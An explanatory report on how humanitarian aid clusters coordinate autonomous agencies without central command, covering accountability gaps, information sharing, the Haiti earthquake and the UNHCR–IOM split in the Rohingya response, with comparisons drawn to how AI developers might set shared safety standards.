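# What humanitarian coordination shows about setting shared AI safety standards without a central authority

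## Organizations that must coordinate but cannot command one another

Many separate organizations provide humanitarian aid after a war or a natural disaster. They include UN agencies such as UNICEF, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and non-governmental organizations (NGOs), which are the most numerous and range from global charities to village associations. None of them is in charge of the rest. Since 2005 they have coordinated through "clusters", groups of organizations that work in one sector, such as health or shelter, and meet under a designated lead agency. The lead agency convenes the group and answers for its performance, but it cannot give the members orders. Companies that develop advanced AI are in a similar position when they try to agree on safety practices, because no company can instruct another and no world regulator has authority over them all.

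According to Humanitarian Action's *Pulse of Coordination 2024*, aid clusters coordinated more than 19,000 partner organizations across 30 operations that year, though the figure may count an organization twice if it belongs to two clusters. NGOs made up 77 percent of the partners and UN bodies only 7 percent. Yet Humanitarian Action's *Cluster coordination at national level* found that UN bodies held 53 percent of the leadership roles. In a typical cluster, then, a UN agency tries to coordinate NGOs that do not work for it.

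Each organization has a mandate, meaning a purpose that its statute, owners or funders bind it to and that it will not give up for the sake of coordination. Mandates are why these organizations exist and why they receive funding, but they also leave gaps. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was founded to protect people who have fled across a border. People who flee but stay inside their own country have many of the same needs, and for years no agency had a clear duty towards them. Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues (2007), in *Cluster Approach Evaluation*, treated these internally displaced people as the classic case of a need that falls between mandates. They wrote that a system of autonomous agencies funded by voluntary contributions has "no locus of accountability for presence or performance", which means that no agency has to respond and no particular agency is at fault if none does.

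### How the clusters came about

The immediate cause was the weak aid response in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2004 and 2005. Agencies then followed a "collaborative approach" to internally displaced people, which in practice meant agreeing in each country how to divide the work. Jan Egeland, the Emergency Relief Coordinator and the UN's top humanitarian official, commissioned four consultants to examine the whole system. They worked from February to June 2005, using questionnaires, interviews and earlier evaluations.

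The *Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues, 2005) found that the UN, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and the NGOs operated as three parallel networks with few links between them. It also found gaps in water and sanitation, shelter, camp management and the protection of civilians from violence. Some gaps were hard to see in advance because organizations declared capacities they did not have. In camp management, nobody had a clear sense of ownership, and NGOs ended up with tasks beyond their competence.

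The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, set up under a 1991 UN General Assembly resolution, is the forum where UN and non-UN aid organizations coordinate. Adinolfi and colleagues called it the most representative humanitarian forum yet established, but observed that its authority was limited because it worked by consensus and its decisions bound no one. Coordination within countries depended too much on the personality and diplomatic skill of whoever held the senior UN post.

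The consultants recommended, among other things, that the IASC assign a lead organization to each sector and develop clusters around the leads, and that its members agree in advance on situations in which IASC decisions would be binding. UNHCR had tried a version of the lead organization idea in the mid-1990s and won little support. The consultants thought a lead would succeed only with transparent terms of reference and strong obligations to consult its partners and account to them.

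The heads of the IASC's member organizations, known as the Principals, agreed to the cluster approach on September 12, 2005, about a month after the review appeared. Non-UN members of the IASC told Stoddard and colleagues that the Emergency Relief Coordinator and his office had pushed the plan through and had decided which organizations would lead which clusters before the full membership discussed it. When an earthquake struck Pakistan in October, agencies used clusters there before anyone had written guidance for them.

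Appointing cluster leads did not give them power over the members. Under the IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006), each agency decides how far to take part, and an organization answers to a cluster lead only if it has specifically committed itself to do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross did not join the clusters but continued to coordinate with the UN.

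Neutrality is one reason UN agencies do not command other aid organizations. In some places where these organizations work, armed groups will let in a neutral charity but turn back anyone who takes instructions from the UN. The Center for Disaster Philanthropy's *UN IASC Cluster Approach* argues that UN agencies should never expect to direct the others because doing so could violate the neutrality, impartiality and independence on which humanitarian agencies rely. It also acknowledges that organizations can undermine voluntary coordination by staying away.

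### Who leads and who reports to whom

The IASC's *Questions and Answers on the Cluster Approach* (2006) defined a cluster as a group with a designated lead working in an area where gaps in the response had been found. The original list of nine therefore left out food, refugees, agriculture and education, because the IASC considered that each already had a clear leader. Food security and education became clusters later, and the list grew to eleven.

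After the funding cuts of 2025, the IASC announced that it would reduce the number of clusters to eight, as the Global Nutrition Cluster reports. *The humanitarian Reset* (Chaiban and Waaijman, 2025) had proposed most of the mergers. The table compares the cluster leads of December 2005 with the most recent ones. Five agencies in the table have not been mentioned yet: the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Food Programme (WFP), the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). OCHA is the UN office that supports humanitarian coordination.

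| Cluster after the mergers | Global lead in December 2005 | Most recent global lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | WHO | WHO |
| Nutrition | UNICEF | UNICEF |
| Water, sanitation and hygiene | UNICEF | UNICEF |
| Protection | UNHCR | UNHCR |
| Shelter, land and site coordination | Shelter: UNHCR in conflicts, IFRC in disasters. Camps: UNHCR in conflicts, IOM in disasters | IOM and IFRC |
| Logistics and emergency telecommunications | Logistics: WFP. Telecommunications: OCHA, UNICEF and WFP | WFP led both before the merger |
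| Food security | No cluster | WFP and FAO |
| Education | No cluster | UNICEF and Save the Children |

IOM and IFRC took over the merged shelter cluster in February 2026, as IFRC (2026) announced. The table has no row for the ninth original cluster, early recovery under the UN Development Programme, because the plan was to fold its work into development coordination.

Global clusters write standards, train people and keep stocks. The response happens within countries, where the Humanitarian Coordinator is the most senior UN humanitarian official. The Coordinator chairs a Humanitarian Country Team of UN agency heads and NGO representatives. OCHA supports the Coordinator and usually convenes the meetings between clusters.

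The decision to start clusters in a country is made at a higher level. According to UNHCR's *Cluster Approach* (2025), the Humanitarian Coordinator requests them, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator activates them with the endorsement of the IASC Principals. Training slides from the Global Logistics Cluster (2026) appear to place the final decision with the Emergency Directors Group, the agencies' heads of emergency operations. The cluster system does not cover refugee crises, which UNHCR coordinates under a separate model.

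A cluster lead answers to the Humanitarian Coordinator, who answers to the Emergency Relief Coordinator. Cluster members are outside this reporting line, and a country's clusters do not report to the global ones. Even the lead agency is only partly within the line, since its staff report to the Humanitarian Coordinator about the sector and to their own headquarters about everything their agency does. In the Country Team, the agency's country head represents both the agency and the cluster, whose interests may differ.

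If a lead performs badly, the Humanitarian Coordinator can talk to it, propose a different arrangement, or take the matter to the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who may bring it to the IASC Principals. The Principals are the heads of the agencies, so the head of the criticized organization normally takes part in the discussion.

Each cluster lead is meant to be the "provider of last resort". When there is a critical gap, the lead must call on its partners to fill it, and if none does, the lead may have to fill it itself. The IASC wrote that without this concept "the element of predictability is lost". But the duty applies only where the lead has access, security and money, and if donors do not pay, the lead only has to keep asking for funds. In practice, this is a promise to try hard, which is useful but much weaker than the phrase suggests. IFRC refused even that when it agreed to convene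 the shelter cluster in natural disasters. It declined to be provider of last resort or to answer to any part of the UN, and it accepted no obligation beyond its own constitution and policies.

### An imagined flood

Suppose a river floods a third of a country, and the government asks for help because it cannot respond alone. The people who have lost their homes are citizens, so the refugee model does not apply. The Humanitarian Coordinator consults the agencies and proposes which of them should lead each part of the response, within 24 hours if possible. UNICEF leads on water and sanitation.

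Forty organizations come to the first water meeting. UNICEF's cluster coordinator asks each where it is working and maps the answers. Eleven are trucking water to the camps around the airport, but none is working in a hill district where 30,000 people are drinking from the river.

Nobody knew this until that meeting, and the map alone prompts one charity to offer to move its trucks to the hills the next morning. A second would like to do the same, but its grant specifies the airport camps and the donor will take three weeks to change it. A third runs clinics for children and regards water trucking as a distraction from its mandate. The coordinator can plead with the second and third but has no authority to send either anywhere.

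One charity's trucks cover perhaps a third of the district, so UNICEF must act as the provider of last resort. If the road is open and safe and UNICEF has funds, it hires trucks. If the road is gone, it presses for access and explains the problem to everyone concerned. If it lacks funds, people drink from the river while it appeals to donors.

Now suppose a test shows that another organization is putting less chlorine in its water than the cluster agreed. The coordinator can raise the matter at the meeting, offer training and inform the Humanitarian Coordinator, but can't stop the trucks. The country's health ministry could stop them, and so could the organization's donor, by withdrawing its grant. Under the UN resolution that set up the IASC, the government of the affected country has the primary responsibility for organizing aid on its territory. In a flood, it may well use that authority.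 In a civil war, where the government is one of the parties, aid agencies may not want it to.

### What accountability requires

Accountability is a relation with three parts: a standard, information about conduct, and someone able to reward or sanction that conduct. It fails if any of these is missing. This narrow meaning is more useful than the one common in aid work, where people use the word for almost anything commendable, from publishing accounts to listening politely.

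In the flood, the cluster can supply the standard, which is the agreed dose of chlorine, and the information, which is the water test. The power to sanction belongs to the donor and the ministry, which may never see the test result. The organization is therefore accountable to its donor for spending the grant as promised, and to the cluster for very little. The cluster does have peer accountability, in which members of equal standing review and criticize one another and a bad reputation serves as the penalty. This can be quite effective among organizations that expect to meet again, but it has little effect on one that is leaving in a month.

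UNHCR says each cluster is accountable to the people affected by a crisis, among others. By the three-part test, this accountability is mostly an aspiration, because a family in the hill district can complain about the water but has no funding to withdraw and often has no other supplier.

The cluster leads are somewhat more accountable. They have written terms of reference, report to the Humanitarian Coordinator, and could in principle lose the role, though Stoddard and colleagues found no country in their study where a poorly performing lead had given it up at the Coordinator's request. Even so, Steets, Binder and colleagues (2010) judged in *Cluster Approach Evaluation II Synthesis Report* that the clusters' benefits already slightly outweighed their costs.

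### The organizations around AI

The same terms fit the organizations that build, use and check AI systems. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their mandates come from company law, founding charters and investors, and include earning money in competition with one another. Some developers release open-weight models, which are trained models that anyone can download and alter. If a developer later finds a fault in such a model, it can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

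Deployers, which may be hospitals, banks or aid agencies, use AI that someone else built and answer to their own patients, customers or donors. External auditors check whether a developer's safeguards work as the developer says. They can produce information, which is one part of accountability, but they usually cannot penalize the developer and often need its permission to investigate. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which several large developers share safety information and draft common practices, does some of the convening that a cluster lead does. Governments can impose sanctions, but only within their own jurisdictions, while the models and their effects cross borders.

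Like the water charities, these organizations affect the same people. A patient who gets dangerous advice from a hospital's chatbot may be relying on the hospital, a software firm that adapted the model and the developer that trained it. Each may have assumed that one of the others tested the model for medical use.

Aid organizations have tried for two decades to set common standards without a central authority, and outside evaluators have recorded their failures in unusual detail. That record is useful because AI companies are attempting something similar and have a much shorter history to learn from. But AI companies differ from aid agencies, above all in profit and rivalry, and these differences could make the lessons inapplicable. This report considers those differences after presenting the cases on both sides.

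## What evaluators found about information, standards and accountability

In the imagined flood, UNICEF's coordinator asked forty organizations where they were working and found that the hill district had no clean water. Real clusters collect the same kind of information in a table that aid workers call the 3W, for "Who does What Where". Each organization reports what it is doing and where, and OCHA combines the reports into a database and maps.

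The table is crude, but it worked. Steets and colleagues interviewed aid workers in six countries for their 2010 evaluation, and most could name a duplication that a cluster had helped to avoid. Often two organizations had discovered, at a meeting or while OCHA was compiling the table, that they were planning similar projects for the same area.

The table was much less useful for planning work in a particular district. In most countries it lacked local detail, and it generally left out whether a project was under way, funded or only proposed. An entry for wells in a northern district might mean twenty finished wells or a proposal that a donor would later turn down. Many aid workers wanted to add "when" and "how". Rough information is enough to catch a duplication, because the two organizations can then talk and sort out the details, but an organization deciding where to dig needs those details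 from the start.

Agencies in the occupied Palestinian territory tried a fuller system, the Gaza Response Activity Database. Steets and colleagues found that systems of this kind were very costly to set up, almost impossible to maintain and hard for local organizations to use. Any such database is hard to keep current because each extra column gives dozens of organizations more to report whenever a project changes, and a cluster cannot make them report it. Even OCHA's ordinary cluster websites usually needed more attention than anyone could give them.

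Smaller databases with one practical use did better. Shelter databases in Haiti and the Palestinian territory exposed people claiming the same aid several times, and an education database in Uganda exposed teachers who were not turning up. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo), the food security cluster listed projects while they were still being planned and were easy to change.

Clusters also failed to retain what they had learned. In Myanmar, coordinators sometimes changed every few weeks and took valuable information with them. Many clusters made this worse by relying mainly on meetings to share information, so anyone who was absent or had just arrived missed what had been said. Five years later, *Exploring Coordination in Humanitarian Clusters* (Knox Clarke and Campbell, 2015) quoted an interviewee with the same complaint, that some clusters change coordinators "as you change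 shirts".

Many clusters have nobody whose only job is to keep the records. According to Humanitarian Action, 50 percent of clusters had dedicated information staff in 2024, down from 52 percent in 2023. That fall may mean little, since 49 of the 271 clusters did not answer the survey. *Inclusive Coordination* (Konyndyk, Saez and Worden, 2020) put the figure at only 34 percent for 2020, so the longer trend may even be upward if OCHA counted in the same way. Some countries changed much more in a single year. Somalia fell from 85 to 42 percent and Ukraine from 91 to 67, while Chad rose from 11 to 56. The share of clusters with a dedicated coordinator fell more than the share with information staff, from 71 to 64 percent, and this was before the funding cuts of 2025.

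### Why agencies kept their own needs assessments

Before an agency starts work, it usually carries out a needs assessment, a survey of what people in an area lack. If agencies shared one survey, they would save money and spare people from answering the same questions repeatedly. In Myanmar and Uganda, people told the evaluators that several organizations had asked them the same or very similar questions.

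The agencies had good reasons, at least from their own point of view, to do their own assessments. An assessment provides the evidence for a funding proposal, and carrying it out gets an organization into an area and introduces it to the people there. An agency that relied on someone else's survey could lose its next grant and its access to the area. Many agencies also had firm internal rules about how to assess needs, which a cluster could not easily change.

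Joint assessments did not solve the problem. Knox Clarke and Campbell found that cluster members took part in them but also continued their own assessments, and generally used their own to decide what to do. In many places, the joint assessment was therefore an additional survey. Its report often came too late or lacked the detail needed to design a project, and it usually covered a single sector, which was little help to organizations working in several. Some donors wanted the information in another format, and some agencies did not trust data that their own staff had not helped to collect. Agencies relied more on joint results for areas they could not reach themselves. Otherwise, they valued the joint assessment for its picture of overall needs and as support for funding applications.

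In the same study, Knox Clarke and Campbell distinguish three levels of coordination. Organizations at the lowest level tell each other what they are doing. Those at the middle level, called alignment, also adjust their own plans in response. Those at the highest level carry out a single shared plan. Most cluster activity was at the middle level, and the researchers thought this was probably the right one, because members who went further would lose more in autonomy and competitive advantage than they would gain. One interviewee described meetings where everyone knows they should be working together but privately resents whoever got to a camp first.

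This rivalry has lasted. *The Multifaceted Responsibilities of Education Clusters* (Affolter and Brown, July 2026) reported that members may withhold data to protect their competitive position. They may also have a good reason to withhold it, because information about a conflict can endanger people or cause political trouble. An outsider who sees only that an organization withheld data can't tell which reason applies.

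Affolter and Brown also report that the framework clusters now use to assess needs across sectors demands analytical skills that small organizations rarely have. It records whether children have access to education, but not whether those who enroll learn anything. Education clusters have yet to show that coordination itself improves the quality or fairness of schooling.

The 2010 evaluation had a similar gap. All six countries had clusters, so Steets and colleagues could not compare them with a similar country that had none. In four of the six, people receiving aid had not noticed a marked change in its quality. The evidence that clusters reduce duplication is much stronger than the evidence that they make people better off.

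### Standards without monitoring

Clusters agreed most easily on concrete things. In Uganda, Haiti and Myanmar they set common rates for cash-for-work programs, which pay people affected by a disaster for jobs such as clearing rubble. Without a common rate, the agency that pays most can draw workers away from the others. Clusters in Uganda also agreed on the contents of a food parcel and on rules for multiplying cassava cuttings without spreading plant disease. More recently, according to Affolter and Brown, 46 organizations running learning sites in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, saved money by buying textbooks together for 305,000 children.

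Even agreements like these could take a long time. One coordinator told Knox Clarke and Campbell that it took four months to get agencies to accept a minimum basket of relief items, and that they still insisted on adding supplementary baskets of their own. Some agencies worried that with full standardization, as another interviewee put it, "it would be difficult to be seen".

Clusters had more success with a few broad rules than with detailed guidance. The shelter cluster in Pakistan wrote ten such rules, and its members ran very different programs within them. Knox Clarke and Campbell explain that organizations sign up more readily the less they have to change. That is surely true, but it is also a weakness, since a rule that requires no one to change achieves little. The Pakistani rules may well have achieved more, as both the agencies and the people they were helping received them well.

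The clusters could not resolve disagreements of principle. In DR Congo and Chad, UNHCR wanted to give aid according to people's status, such as whether they had fled their homes, while most other organizations wanted to give it according to need. No cluster in either country could settle this, and the global clusters had not tried. Some members also resisted global standards that they thought did not suit local conditions. For instance, they feared that supplying the standard amount of water per person would cause tension with neighboring communities.

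Steets and colleagues found no evidence that any cluster had developed a way to check whether members kept to the standards they had agreed on. For some standards this may not matter much. An agency that pays less than the agreed wage will soon hear about it, because workers talk to each other. But someone has to test the water in a tank to know how much chlorine it contains.

The evaluators' explanation was that cluster coordinators and lead agencies did not see "policing" as their role and felt that monitoring would conflict with partnership. Partnership was not a central part of the original reform, and the IASC added it only after non-UN organizations complained that the whole plan was top-down and centered on the UN. If UN agencies had started inspecting NGOs, they would have confirmed that complaint. Inspection would have been even more awkward in several clusters, especially those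 led by WFP and UNHCR, because the lead agency was paying most of the members to carry out its projects.

This explains the clusters' reluctance but does not fully justify it. The principles of partnership that UN agencies and NGOs had agreed on include transparency and responsibility, and neither seems to rule out testing the water. A cluster could also check without punishing, by testing every member's water, including the lead agency's, showing all the members the results, and leaving any penalty to donors and the health ministry.

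People object less to inspection when it is mutual, and one coordinator in Knox Clarke and Campbell's study had arranged it that way. The members reviewed and endorsed the coordinator's annual work plan and used it to judge the coordinator's performance. The coordinator judged the members' performance by their project plans.

By 2024, 64 percent of clusters were carrying out a formal review called performance monitoring, according to Humanitarian Action. The review covers how well the cluster coordinates, not whether its members meet technical standards.

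### The exception in DR Congo

In five of the six countries Steets and colleagues studied, the lead agencies had minimal accountability to the Humanitarian Coordinator. Humanitarian Coordinators usually had other jobs, such as running the UN's development work in the country or serving as deputy head of a peacekeeping mission, and many had little background in humanitarian aid.

They also heard little about the clusters. Cluster coordinators reported through the heads of their own agencies, who often did not know what was happening in the clusters and would have had little incentive to pass on bad news. OCHA could gather the information instead, but it had no formal authority over the coordinators and depended on its own capacity in each country.

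DR Congo was the exception. OCHA's office there unofficially assessed the clusters twice a year and gave the results to the Humanitarian Coordinator, who could then press particular lead agencies to do their job. Steets and colleagues wrote that the Coordinator could do this only because OCHA supplied the information.

The standard and the Humanitarian Coordinator's formal powers were much the same in all six countries, the standard because lead agencies had the same general terms of reference. DR Congo added the second part of the three-part test, information about conduct, and this alone made a weak office noticeably stronger.

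This is only one case, though. DR Congo also had a pooled fund for aid projects, which may have given agencies another reason to cooperate, and its Humanitarian Coordinator was willing to use the information. The assessments' unofficial status probably helped too, since agencies might have fought over an official scorecard. But it also made the arrangement fragile, because OCHA could stop at any time without breaking a rule.

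Sanctions remained the weakest part. In 2020 agencies still almost never lost a cluster for leading it badly, and Konyndyk and colleagues pointed out that they did not lose much money either, because donors treated cluster leadership as a minor part of an agency's work.

Peer accountability worked better, although it was not a goal of the reform. When clusters prepared joint funding appeals, members reviewed each other's project proposals, and UN agencies had to accept criticism from NGOs. In DR Congo, organizations presented their activities to one another, which helped prevent bad practices. In Haiti, cluster members demanded more commitment and better leadership from the lead agencies. The evaluators thought accountability to peers and to the people receiving aid mattered at least as much for quality as accountability to the Humanitarian Coordinator.

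A review of proposals meets the three-part test fairly well, because the appeal has criteria, the project sheet describes what the organization intends to do, and a proposal that is rated poorly may get no money. Members have much less leverage once the donor has paid. The evaluators recommended better ways to follow up on what members had agreed to do, because peer accountability tended to lapse at that stage.

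However, peers are also competitors. One respondent to the evaluators' survey described cluster meetings at which organizations voted publicly on each other's proposals. The respondent said that large, famous organizations were approved at once, while local and lesser-known ones were rejected immediately. This is a single account, but it is plausible. Established organizations that decide who gets money have an interest in keeping newcomers out, and they can do so while sincerely believing that they are upholding quality.

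The people receiving aid had the least influence. In Chad, the health cluster decided to move a health center from a camp for displaced people to a village and failed to tell the people in the camp.

### What kept local organizations out

Local organizations could join the clusters in most countries, but few took much part. Meetings were often in English or French, with no translation and a lot of jargon, and many took place in capitals that were far away and expensive to reach. Clusters distributed their documents over the internet. Some local organizations did not know about the meetings, and small ones could not spare anyone to attend. Those that did attend might spend the meeting discussing a funding appeal that would give local groups almost nothing. International organizations had little incentive to bring them in.

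Haiti was the extreme case. An earthquake struck the capital, Port-au-Prince, on January 12, 2010, and killed about 230,000 people by the government's estimate. More than 1,000 international organizations had provided aid by May. Grünewald and Binder began fieldwork for *Inter-agency real-time evaluation in Haiti* (2010) less than three months after the earthquake. They interviewed about 150 Haitians in camps, neighborhoods and villages, and about 170 people from aid agencies and Haitian institutions.

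The clusters met at the UN peacekeeping mission's logistics base, which Haitians found difficult to enter, and spoke English, although Haiti's languages are French and Creole. Local officials in Léogâne, a town near the capital, told the evaluators three months later that they felt "like strangers" in their own city.

The clusters were also overloaded. Early meetings on health and shelter often had more than 200 participants, and coordinators received several hundred emails a day. WHO and IFRC responded by splitting the work between a small group, called a "baby cluster", which decided on strategy, and a large open meeting for sharing information. Grünewald and Binder considered this good practice, and it clearly helped. But it made a seat in the small group much more valuable, and the government had one only in some cases.

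Haitians carried out their own needs assessments, counted the people living in affected areas and surveyed the damage, but aid agencies ignored the results. Many aid workers wrongly assumed that Haitians had no capacity left to respond. Leaders of neighborhood committees usually knew how many people were in each household and who had registered twice.

International agencies ran a joint assessment with a questionnaire that could take three hours to answer, and the results came several weeks later. Three months after the earthquake, agencies were still discussing how many people they were supposed to help. The evaluators advised that information is better "70% right on time than 100% right too late".

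Excluding local people was unfair, and it also made the information worse. It led to some bad mistakes, too. Many people had left the capital to stay with relatives in the countryside, but agencies failed to support the families who took them in. Those families used up their food and then ate the seed they had saved for planting. Many of their guests went back to the ruined city, adding to the pressure there.

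Agencies defended the exclusion by saying that they needed to act quickly. Planning with a divided local community does take time, and local NGOs themselves admitted that Haitian civil society was difficult for outsiders to work with. But local help could make it faster to carry out the plan. In one neighborhood, Bristout-Bobin, agencies organized an aid distribution with the local committee. People waited less than an hour, and almost every package could be traced to the person entitled to it. At other distributions, people stood in the sun for several hours without knowing what they would get.

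The best-run part of the response also relied on Haitians. DINEPA, the national water authority, hosted the water cluster's meetings, and a month after the earthquake more than 900,000 people were each receiving about five liters of safe water a day. Sanitation went much worse, partly because DINEPA lacked the capacity to lead it. Local leadership produced good results where Haitians had the means to lead, but it was not enough by itself.

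The disaster itself caused some of these problems. The earthquake had devastated the Haitian government and the UN mission, and no system of coordination would have worked smoothly in its aftermath. Other problems, such as holding the meetings in English, came from decisions people made.

Language has probably become less of a barrier since then. Konyndyk and colleagues cite OCHA's figures for 2020, when 55 percent of national clusters and 79 percent of subnational clusters reported meeting in an official or local language. These figures may make the meetings look more accessible than they were, because English or French is an official language in many of these countries. Affolter and Brown found in 2026 that a lack of translators into local languages still frequently hindered participation.

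Local organizations have since joined in large numbers without gaining much control. In 2024 local and national NGOs made up 47 percent of cluster partners but held only 7 percent of leadership roles, according to Humanitarian Action. They held 27 percent of the seats in the strategic advisory groups, the successors of Haiti's baby clusters.

It is less clear how much local organizations' participation improves a cluster's work. Knox Clarke and Campbell report a survey of food security clusters in which people who thought local organizations were well represented also tended to say that the cluster had a common strategy. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Their views on local representation were less closely correlated with their views on the cluster's overall effectiveness, at 0.29. Both correlations are between opinions, and they could also be because well-run clusters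 are better at attracting local members.

Including local groups in coordination meetings doesn't give them money for staff. One cluster in Pakistan sent out its agenda in advance and tried to decide by consensus, but international NGOs and UN agencies still ended up with most of the work. In education clusters, where 60 percent of the partners are local, plans to give local groups more money often fail because they cannot meet donors' requirements for audits and risk management.

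## Two UN agencies with overlapping mandates in the Rohingya response

Unlike the organizations in most of the disputes described so far, UNHCR and IOM did not agree on who was supposed to lead the response to the Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh in 2017. Each had a reasonable claim, and each ended up managing about half of the world's largest refugee settlement.

### Which system applies

UNHCR coordinates refugee responses under its own Refugee Coordination Model rather than through clusters. The model dates from 2013, but *Independent evaluation of UNHCR's emergency response to the Rohingya refugees influx* (Sida, Jahan and colleagues, 2018) traces the practice to 1971, when 10 million people took refuge in India during Bangladesh's war of independence.

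Under the refugee model, UNHCR is accountable for the whole response. It argues for this arrangement because refugees depend on a foreign government for rights such as identity papers, schooling and, above all, protection from being sent back. UNHCR thinks one agency should press the government for these rights, and that these rights should shape every part of the response instead of being one sector among many.

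Some crises fall under both systems, because a country can host refugees while its own citizens are displaced. A joint note by UNHCR and OCHA covers how to divide the work in such cases. According to ICVA's *A strategic briefing for NGOs* (2025), the refugee model covers 51 countries through eight regional plans and often overlaps with IASC coordination. Yet when funding fell in 2025, priorities for the two systems were set quite independently.

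A crisis can also fall under neither UNHCR's refugee model nor the cluster system. In practice, UNHCR can use its model only if the host government accepts that the people who crossed its border are refugees. If the government calls them migrants, UNHCR may have no permission to help them, and the clusters were not designed for people who have fled from abroad. Most Rohingya in Bangladesh were in this position for years.

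### The government's choice

The Rohingya are a Muslim minority from Myanmar, which disputes their citizenship. They had fled to Bangladesh in large numbers in 1978, the early 1990s and 2016. By 2017 the Bangladeshi government recognized only about 34,000 of them as refugees, who lived in two registered camps where UNHCR worked. Another 200,000 to 300,000 lived mostly in makeshift settlements, and the government called them "Undocumented Myanmar Nationals".

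UNHCR had tried to have this larger group treated as refugees. The government fell out with the agency over the issue and in 2012 asked its representative to leave the country. In 2014, a national strategy gave the work to IOM, the migration agency. When at least 75,000 more people arrived after October 2016, IOM set up the Inter-Sector Coordination Group, loosely modeled on the clusters. UNHCR became the lead on protection within it, but the government objected to the language of protection in the group's first joint plan and delayed it for months.

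On August 25, 2017, the Rohingya began to flee a campaign of extreme violence by Myanmar's army. By the end of October, 609,000 had crossed the border. UNHCR sent emergency staff in the first week, although it didn't know whether it could work outside the two registered camps. On September 14 the government issued a 22-point directive that let UNHCR work outside them but left IOM in the lead. Sida and colleagues judged that UNHCR had been constrained for about four weeks. Much of the early help came from local people, Bangladeshi charities and the Bangladesh Army.

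The government had the right to choose who led aid on its territory, and its choice suited its policy that the Rohingya should stay only temporarily. Sida and Schenkenberg (2019) explain in *Synthesis of Rohingya Response Evaluations of IOM, UNICEF and UNHCR* that the government believed any preparation for a longer stay would relieve the pressure on Myanmar to take them back. Putting the refugee agency in charge may well have looked like such preparation.

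### Three leaders with equal authority

UNHCR's operation grew quickly, and by mid-October it was one of the largest in the area. That month IOM and OCHA divided the main settlement into two parts, despite UNHCR's concerns. UNHCR managed one and IOM the other. The official purpose was to improve coordination on the ground, but the division also eased the growing antagonism between UNHCR and IOM.

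In January 2018 the heads of the agencies agreed to share leadership as well. A Strategic Executive Group in the capital, Dhaka, gave equal authority to the country heads of IOM and UNHCR and to the UN Resident Coordinator, whose main concern was development. A senior coordinator on loan from UNHCR ran the Inter-Sector Coordination Group in Cox's Bazar, the district where the camps are, and reported to all three. Sida and colleagues called this arrangement a "messy hybrid".

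| | Cluster system | Refugee Coordination Model | Bangladesh in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall lead | Humanitarian Coordinator | UNHCR | Resident Coordinator, IOM and UNHCR jointly |
| Sector leads | A lead agency for each sector, often with a government or NGO partner | UNHCR together with UN agencies or NGOs | UN agencies, mostly with NGO partners |
| UNHCR's role | Protection, and shelter and camps in conflicts | The whole response | Protection, and management of about half the camps |

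Three leaders jointly led the entire response in Bangladesh. UNHCR now advises against appointing two UN agencies to lead even a single cluster together, because this "dilutes accountability and complicates decision-making".

### What the arrangement cost

The clearest drawback was delay. When a sector group proposed a standard, the agency not leading that sector might reject it because it had its own. The sector group could not settle the disagreement, so it went to the heads of the UN offices in Cox's Bazar. The hardest questions needed agreement in Dhaka among three equals, who often postponed them.

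One such question was who should represent the refugees. In the first weeks, the Bangladesh Army had appointed some of them, called Majhis, to pass on information and help organize aid. The Majhis soon controlled the lists of people entitled to aid, and refugees began to complain of abuses. UNHCR wanted to replace them quickly with elected committees. IOM wanted to move more slowly, largely because it had no data on where each household lived and so relied on the Majhis to organize its distributions.

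UNHCR did have such data. It had worked with a government office to count more than 125,000 families by early November 2017, but there was no data-sharing agreement until July 2018. By late 2018, four camps that UNHCR managed had elected representatives, while the response as a whole still had no policy on elections. IOM and UNHCR may have disagreed about elections in any case, but some of what looked like a disagreement of principle arose because UNHCR had a list that IOM lacked.

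The division of the camps also affected NGOs and refugees. NGOs depended on one or both agencies for money and legal status, and told the evaluators that the feud between the agencies made their work harder. Apart from protection staff, UNHCR staff rarely entered the camps IOM managed, and IOM staff rarely entered those UNHCR managed. Refugees received different services depending on which agency managed their camp.

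Protection was slow to improve. In July 2018, 61 percent of women still had no access to a women's center, down from 87 percent at the start of the year. Women needed locks and chains to use latrines and bathing areas safely, but a delivery of 80,000 reached UNHCR only on August 15, almost a year after the influx began. The divided leadership doesn't explain all of this. UNHCR didn't need IOM's agreement to buy locks, and Sida and colleagues found that some basic safety measures were no better in the camps UNHCR managed than in those IOM managed.

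The response also kept mortality below emergency levels for most of the first year, even though the main settlement was twice as densely populated as Dhaka. Before the 2018 monsoon, UNHCR commissioned a map of flood and landslide risks with IOM's support, which showed that about 150,000 people might be in danger. The two agencies were fighting over who was in charge, but they and WFP then formed a joint engineering team that drained hillsides and prepared safer land. By the time the evaluators wrote their report, floods and landslides had killed only one refugee.

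### The case for each agency

UNHCR argued that it had the international mandate to protect refugees, long experience doing so, and an agreed model that everyone else was supposed to follow. Many of the other organizations had worked mainly in natural disasters or with people displaced inside their own countries, and knew little about refugee law. UNHCR staff also argued that with a single lead agency, everyone would know who was responsible.

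IOM argued that the government had asked it to coordinate. It had worked in the makeshift settlements for years, and its coordination group was already there when the refugees arrived. IOM's evaluators recommended pragmatism and, as Sida and Schenkenberg report, observed that changing coordination arrangements does not automatically change how agencies behave.

Each agency commissioned its own evaluation, and the conclusions differ partly by agency. Sida and colleagues, working for UNHCR, recommended that UNHCR seek to become the single lead. A third team, Schenkenberg, Luff and colleagues (2018), wrote *Evaluation of UNICEF's response to the Rohingya refugee crisis in Bangladesh* for UNICEF, which was not competing for the overall lead. Like the UNHCR team, they thought that designing a new structure had wasted time when an agreed model already existed.

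The synthesis of the three evaluations concluded that combining the cluster approach with the refugee model was a poor decision, and that either standard arrangement alone would have been more predictable. This is probably right, but the synthesis is not fully independent, because its two authors had led the evaluations for UNHCR and UNICEF.

The evaluators' evidence is stronger for having a single lead than for UNHCR being able to fill that role in September 2017. The government had just chosen IOM. If UNHCR had insisted on following the model, it might have lost its new access, and the realistic alternative to the hybrid may have been IOM leading alone.

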